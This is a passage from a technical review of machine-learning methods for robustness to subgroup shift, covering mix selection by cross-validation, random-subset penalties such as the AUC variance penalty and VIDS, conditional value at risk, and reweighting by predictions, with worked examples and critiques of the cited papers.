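|---|---|---|
| Full correction | Test shares | None |
| Holstege and colleagues' optimised weights | Test shares, or the goal of protecting the worst group | Validation examples from every group, and a model that is cheap to refit |
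| Asiaee and Aryan's shrinkage | Test shares | Enough minority examples for cross-validation |
| Pan and colleagues' allocation | Assumed to be balanced | Accuracy in each group, and a model of the features |
| Scaling laws | Test shares or another goal | Trial runs with several mixes |

None of them has to use labelled test data to choose the mix. If we know the test shares, we can proceed as follows:

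1. Divide the training data into folds with the same mix of groups, before any resampling.
2. Choose a few mixes between the training mix and the test mix, for example none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way.
3. For each mix, train on all but one fold and measure the loss in each bin of the remaining fold. Repeat until every fold has served for validation.
4. Average the losses over bins, weighted by the test shares, and choose the mix with the lowest result.
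5. Retrain with that mix on all the data, and use the test set once, to evaluate the final model.

Step 3 should use the same kind of correction as the final model. If a large network fits every training example, changing the loss weights may have little effect, so the candidates should be subsets with different subgroup proportions, or different weights for retraining the last layer.

The comparison in step 4 is often noisy. In the camera example with 10,000 photographs, a validation set containing one fifth of the data has only 40 night-time photographs. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of the photographs in every bin, the difference between their weighted error rates has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Using all five folds reduces this to roughly 0.5 points, which is still larger than most of the gains on Adult.

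When the results don't show which candidate mix is best, a mix halfway between the training share and the test share is a cautious choice. In the example with one number, the best r always lies between those two shares, and a mix's excess error is proportional to the square of its distance from the best r. The midpoint is at most half the interval away from the best r, so its excess error is at most a quarter of the worst case for no correction or full correction.

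## Do methods trained on random subsets become more robust?

One of many small random subsets of the training data may resemble the unknown mix of subgroups in the test data, but we can't tell which. Methods built on such subsets, or synthetic environments, therefore train a model to do about equally well on all of them.

Training on random subsets does not by itself make a method more robust. Every training example is equally likely to land in a random subset, so the average loss over many subsets is the average loss over the training data. Any gain in robustness has to come from something else the method adds, such as a penalty on differences between subsets.

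### Sampling a few classes at a time

*Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2023) develops such a method for systems that decide whether two images belong to the same class. In face recognition, each person is a class, and the people at test time are all new. The subgroups are sets of classes that share an attribute, such as blond people, and nobody knows in advance which attribute will become more common.

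The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and d is the distance between the lists for two images. The contrastive loss is d² for a same-class pair and (margin − d)² for a different-class pair that is closer than the margin, so training pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes at least a margin apart.

A training step has four parts:

1. Draw n small subsets of the classes, with k classes in each.
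2. For every class in a subset, draw r pairs of images from that class and r pairs that combine it with another class in the subset.
3. Calculate the average loss and the AUC in each subset. The AUC is the chance that a random same-class pair is closer together than a random different-class pair.
4. Adjust the network to lower the average loss plus λ times the variance of the AUC across subsets.

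Small subsets often have unusual mixes of class types. For example, if two of six classes are of a rare type, one in five subsets of three classes contains both, and the rare type is then in the majority.

Slavutsky and Benjamini penalise differences in AUC because differences in loss can be misleading. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and all same-class pairs are 0.1 apart. If the different-class pairs are 0.3 apart in one subset and 0.4 apart in another, the losses on those pairs are 0.04 and 0.01, but the AUC is 1 in both subsets. Because the AUC counts correctly ordered pairs, it changes in jumps, so Slavutsky and Benjamini replace each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth sigmoid function for training.

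To learn to tell two minority classes apart, the network needs subsets that contain at least two of them. Let φ₀ be the probability that a subset contains no minority class and φ₁ the probability that it contains exactly one. For at least one of the n subsets to contain two or more with probability 1 − α, we need

n = log α / log(φ₀ + φ₁)

If K of the N classes are minority classes, then

φ₀ = C(N − K, k) / C(N, k)

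φ₁ = K · C(N − K, k − 1) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k classes from N. The paper's formula for φ₁ has k where k − 1 should be. With 100 classes, 10 minority classes and k = 2, it gives about 8, which can't be a probability.

The experiments seem to use the correct version. For two-class subsets and a 10% minority, φ₀ + φ₁ is about 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99. With α = 0.5, this gives n ≈ 69, and the simulations use 68. Each training step therefore has about a 50% chance of including at least one pair of minority classes. Each step uses new subsets, so the network trains on many such pairs overall. But they are still only 1% of all class pairs, the same as in ordinary training, so the penalty has to give them more weight.

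### Results with the AUC penalty

In the simulations, the classes come in two types. Ten features separate classes of the common type well, ten others do so for the rare type, and five work moderately well for both. The rare type is in the majority at test time. The table shows the AUC on these shifted test data. The simulation figures are averages over ten runs.

| Data | Minority share in training | Ordinary training | Subsets without penalty | Subsets with AUC penalty |
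|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5% | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.767 |
| Simulation | 10% | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Simulation | 30% | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.881 |
| Butterflies | 10% | 0.786 | – | 0.838 |
| CelebA | 5% | 0.666 | – | 0.697 |

In the simulations, training on random subsets without a penalty does no better than ordinary training, as we would expect. The penalty helps when the minority is small. With a 5% minority, the AUC of ordinary training falls from 0.948 on unshifted data to 0.731 on shifted data, and the penalty recovers about a sixth of this loss. It does not measurably reduce AUC on unshifted data. Ordinary training relies mainly on the features that separate the common type, while training with the penalty moves weight to the other two sets of features.

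The butterfly experiment uses species from two families. One family provides 10% of the species in training and 90% at test time. In the CelebA experiment, 5% of the people are blond in training and 95% are blond at test time.

The evidence from real images is weaker than it looks from the averages. For the butterflies, the gain of 0.052 is about as large as the standard deviation across runs with the penalty (0.049). The paired tests, which compare methods run by run, give adjusted p-values of 0.038 for the butterflies and 0.006 for CelebA.

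On these two data sets, Slavutsky and Benjamini report only p-values for training on subsets without a penalty. There is no sign of a gain on the butterflies (p = 0.77), but there is on CelebA (p = 0.015), so part of the improvement on CelebA may not come from the penalty. Sampling by class may help there because it gives every person the same weight, even though some celebrities have many more photographs than others.

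A strength of these experiments is that the researchers chose how large to make the penalty without using hair colour or butterfly family. Instead, they invented an attribute by ranking the examples along the direction in which the data vary most and treating the top 10% as the minority. The gains came mainly from pairs of different minority classes. On CelebA, for example, the network got better at telling different blond people apart.

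Penalising the variance of the loss instead of the AUC gave 0.729 in simulations with a 5% minority and 0.811 with a 10% minority. These results are almost the same as those of ordinary training, although the paper's text describes a clear improvement. The same penalty gave 0.805 on the butterflies and 0.676 on CelebA, both between the results for ordinary training and the AUC penalty.

### A prior that depends on the test input

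The loss-variance penalty appears again in VIDS, Slavutsky and Blei's method for estimating how uncertain a prediction is when the inputs have shifted. VIDS is Bayesian, so it works with a distribution over model weights instead of a single best set.

Usually, this distribution depends only on the training data, which may be a problem. Suppose a logistic regression has two inputs, and the second, x₂, is 0.5 in every training example. If we ignore the first input, models with scores of 2x₂ and 2 − 2x₂ both give a score of 1 throughout the training data. But for a test example with x₂ = 3, their scores are 6 and −4, which correspond to probabilities of 99.8% and 1.8%. We can tell from the test input, before we know its label, that the choice between the models matters.

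Slavutsky and Blei therefore let the prior, the distribution over weights before seeing any labels, depend on the test input x*. For two classes, the prior probability of the weights θ is proportional to

exp( Σ log[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] + log[p*(1 − p*)] )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the first class for training input i, and p* is the same for the test input. Since p(1 − p) is largest at one half, the prior favours weights that leave the model undecided. All else being equal, weights that give p* = 50% have about 25 times the prior probability of weights that give p* = 99%.

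Taken literally, this prior is very cautious. Each labelled training example contributes one factor of p from its label and p(1 − p) from the prior, where p is now the probability of the correct class. The product p²(1 − p) is largest at p = 2/3, so even a very flexible model would be drawn towards only 67% confidence on its own training examples. In the experiments, Slavutsky and Blei make the prior much weaker by multiplying the term that ties the weights to it by between 0.001 and 0.01. With a multiplier of 0.005, the 67% rises to 99.5%.

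The weights now depend on the test input, so VIDS has to learn a rule for choosing them:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and keep its features fixed.
2. Draw a synthetic training set of n examples and a synthetic test set of m examples, both at random with replacement from the real training data.
3. For each synthetic test example, give a second network the example's features and the average features of the synthetic training set. Its output is a mean and a variance for every weight in the final layer.
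4. Draw weights from this distribution. Score them by how well they fit the labels of the synthetic training set, minus a penalty for departing from the prior.
5. Adjust the second network to raise the total score over all the pairs of sets.

The small test set can have an unusual mix, but the score doesn't use the test set's labels. It uses labels from the synthetic training set, which is so large that its mix varies little. With 5,000 draws and a 10% minority, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the minority's share is between about 9.2% and 10.8% in 95% of the training sets. The method therefore doesn't measure how well a model predicts labels when the mix shifts strongly.

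VIDS is also meant to penalise the variance of the score between environments. The published formula adds this variance to an objective that training maximises, which would reward unequal performance. This is presumably a sign error, since the text calls the term a penalty. The algorithm in the appendix omits the variance term, although the listed settings give it a weight of 0.001 in every experiment.

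### How well does VIDS predict after a shift?

Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with three methods, DUE, SNGP and DUL, that estimate uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training data or how unusual it is. They began with two artificial problems, each with 500 training and 500 test examples:

- In the regression problem, the output equals the input plus noise, and the noise grows with the input. Training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and test inputs between 0 and 1.
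- In the classification problem, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the training data contain none between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Measure | VIDS | DUE | SNGP | DUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, root-mean-square error | 0.068 | 0.110 | 0.488 | 0.081 |
| Classification, accuracy | 90.0% | 88.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| Classification, calibration error | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.099 | 0.018 |

These are good results. In the regression problem, noise alone produces an error of about 0.058, so VIDS is close to the best possible. But the random subsets can't have helped by resembling the test data, because the test data violate the support condition. Half of the regression test inputs and about 26% of the classification test inputs lie where there are no training inputs. Every subset's L1 distance from the test distribution is therefore at least 1 in the regression problem and at least about 0.52 in the classification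 problem. VIDS probably did well because of its prior or the form of its model.

On real data, VIDS had the highest average accuracy in all six image experiments. Three used CIFAR-10 images with blurring or changed contrast, and three used CelebA portraits. All six used the 90/10 reversal described at the start. In the CelebA experiments, for instance, the networks had to recognise blond hair after the share of people with pale skin changed.

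The researchers split each of three small regression data sets, on house prices, concrete strength and wine quality, into two clusters. They took 90% of the training data from the more spread-out cluster and 90% of the test data from the tighter one. VIDS had the lowest average error on all three data sets, though its lead was small on some.

These real-data results all measure accuracy or prediction error. They don't show whether VIDS gives reliable uncertainty estimates on real data, which is what it was designed to do. The comparison also leaves out ordinary training, group DRO and any other method for balancing subgroups.

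The preprint doesn't compare VIDS with and without the subsets under the same prior, so we can't tell what the subsets contribute. It also doesn't test VIDS without the variance penalty.

### Do the subsets come close to the test mix?

Slavutsky and Blei prove that if every test bin has training examples and we draw enough random subsets, at least one is likely to come close to the test mix. But they drew far too few subsets for this guarantee to apply. For CIFAR-10, they drew ten synthetic test sets of 20 images at each of 25 steps, or 250 sets in total. If the minority makes up 10% of the training data, the chance that any of these sets is at least half minority is about 0.2%. The set with the most minority images typically contains six or seven.

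The minority makes up 90% of the test data. A set of 20 images needs at least 16 from the minority to come within an L1 distance of 0.2 of this mix. The chance that any of the 250 sets has that many is about 1 in 12 billion, so the guarantee can't explain the results.

A better argument for using random subsets is that none of them has to match the test mix. With two groups, a fixed model's average loss is linear in the minority's share, so if the loss is the same at shares of 5% and 30%, it is the same at every share, including 90%. We therefore need only a few subsets with different mixes and a precise measurement of the loss on each.

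Twenty examples don't allow a precise measurement, and drawing more subsets doesn't help. Consider two classifiers and a training set with a 10% minority:

| | Error rate, majority | Error rate, minority | Error rate, training mix | Error rate, reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Classifier B | 10% | 30% | 12% | 28% |

Classifiers A and B each have a 12% chance of misclassifying a random training example. The number of errors in a random subset of 20 examples therefore follows the same binomial distribution for both, and the error rate has a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points between subsets. Even with unlimited subsets, a penalty on this variation can't distinguish A from B, although B does much worse on the reversed mix.

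Losses that measure how wrong each prediction is carry more information, but they have the same problem. For subsets of m independently drawn examples, the variance of the average loss is the variance of the individual losses divided by m, so it depends on how large the losses are but not on which examples belong to the same group. The penalty discourages very large losses wherever they occur, which helps the minority if most of the large losses are in that group.

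The argument doesn't apply exactly to VIDS, since its final layer changes with the test input. It also doesn't apply to the class subsets, each of which contains images from only two classes. If the network confuses those two classes, the subset's AUC is low. The class labels provide a grouping that random subsets of individual examples lack, which may explain why the AUC penalty works. But the penalty responds to any two classes that are hard to tell apart, including two similar species from the majority family.

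### Guarding against the worst subset

Instead of drawing subsets at random, we could train directly for the worst one. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst fraction a of the training examples. It equals

the minimum over η of [ η + (1/a) · average of max(0, ℓᵢ − η) ]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. At the minimum, η is the threshold that separates the worst fraction from the rest, so only examples with losses above η affect the model.

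This objective provides a guarantee without requiring group labels. If the density ratios between the training and test data are at most M, the test loss can't be higher than the average loss over the 1/M of the training data with the highest loss. The objective doesn't involve sampling, so the guarantee doesn't depend on drawing the right subset.

However, the guarantee can be too pessimistic to be useful. In the three-bin camera example, where M is 15, the classifier with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% mislabels 10.4% of the training data and 16% of the test mix. The worst fifteenth of the training data consists entirely of mislabelled photographs, so the guarantee only limits the test error rate to at most 100%. If we know the bins and allow only their shares to change, a density ratio of at most 15 means that night-time photographs can make up at most 30% of the test data. The highest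 possible error rate is then 16%, the same as the actual rate on the test mix.

The worst subset may also not correspond to any real subgroup. If 7% of the training labels are wrong, a model that has learned the true pattern has its largest losses on those examples, so training on the worst fifteenth would push it towards the wrong labels. We could reduce this problem by averaging the losses of similar inputs before choosing the worst ones, but we would have to decide which inputs are similar, much as we do when we choose bins.

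Penalising the variance of individual losses has a related effect, since

average loss + λ · variance = maximum over weights w of [ weighted average loss − average of (w − 1)² / (4λ) ]

where the weights average 1 and may be negative. The maximum occurs when each example has the weight 1 + 2λ(ℓᵢ − average loss). A variance penalty therefore also protects against populations with more of the examples that the model gets badly wrong, but more gently than conditional value at risk.

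### Reweighting by the model's own predictions

A narrower set of shifts could avoid some of this pessimism. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a set of possible test distributions large enough to cover the relevant shifts may include distributions that could never arise, while a smaller set may omit relevant shifts. They consider only shifts that make some predicted values more common and others less common. (This is not the Yang who led *Change is Hard*.)

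The method is for regression with squared error. It sorts the training examples by the model's prediction and treats the examples with predictions below each threshold as a synthetic environment. It then compares the total squared error below the threshold with the total we would expect if the error were spread evenly over the predictions. The penalty is the squared difference between these totals, averaged over all thresholds. It is zero if and only if the average squared error is the same at every predicted value. These environments aren't drawn at random, so the method doesn't rely on chance to produce a useful subset.

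Suppose the average squared error is 1 for the lower half of the predictions and 3 for the upper half. The overall average is then 2, and the penalty is 1/12. Yang and colleagues prove that minimising the average error plus λ times the penalty is equivalent to minimising the average error under the worst smooth reweighting of the predictions, after a deduction for extreme weights. In this example with λ = 1, the worst weights rise from 0.75 for the lowest predictions to 1.25 for the highest, and the weighted average error is 2.17 before the deduction. If λ is above 4, some of the worst weights are negative, so they no longer describe a real population. The objective then gives only an upper limit on the error, after the deduction, for real populations.

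The researchers also want to recover the causal relationship between inputs and output. They assume that the output is a function of its causes plus noise, and that the noise is independent of that function's value. The causal function then has the same average squared error at every predicted value, so its penalty is zero. Other functions can also have zero penalty, so the proof must also assume that none of their predictions are correlated with the noise. We can't test this last assumption with data from a single population.

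This assumption can fail when the inputs and the output are jointly Gaussian. The errors of ordinary least squares are then independent of the inputs, so its penalty is zero. It also has the lowest average error, so the method returns the ordinary least squares solution for any λ, even if that solution isn't causal.

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions about the noise, the method recovered the causal function and stayed accurate after changes to variables that the output influences. The researchers also combined the penalty with DRIG, a method that learns from several observed environments, and tested the combination on measurements of gene activity in human cells whose genes had been perturbed. It had the lowest worst-case error in most settings, but because it also used observed environments, this doesn't test whether synthetic ones are enough.

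For subgroup shift, the main weakness is that groups can differ in error but have the same distribution of predictions. Suppose a model estimates animals' weights from photographs, with an average squared error of 1 indoors and 5 outdoors, and its predictions have the same distribution in both settings. If 90% of the photographs at every predicted value are indoor ones, the average error at each value is 1.4, so the penalty is zero. If 90% are outdoor ones instead, the error rises to 4.6, and no reweighting by predicted value would have revealed the problem.

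The penalty is also a poor fit for classification. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the expected squared error of a prediction p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 10%. The penalty would therefore count against a classifier for giving accurate probabilities.
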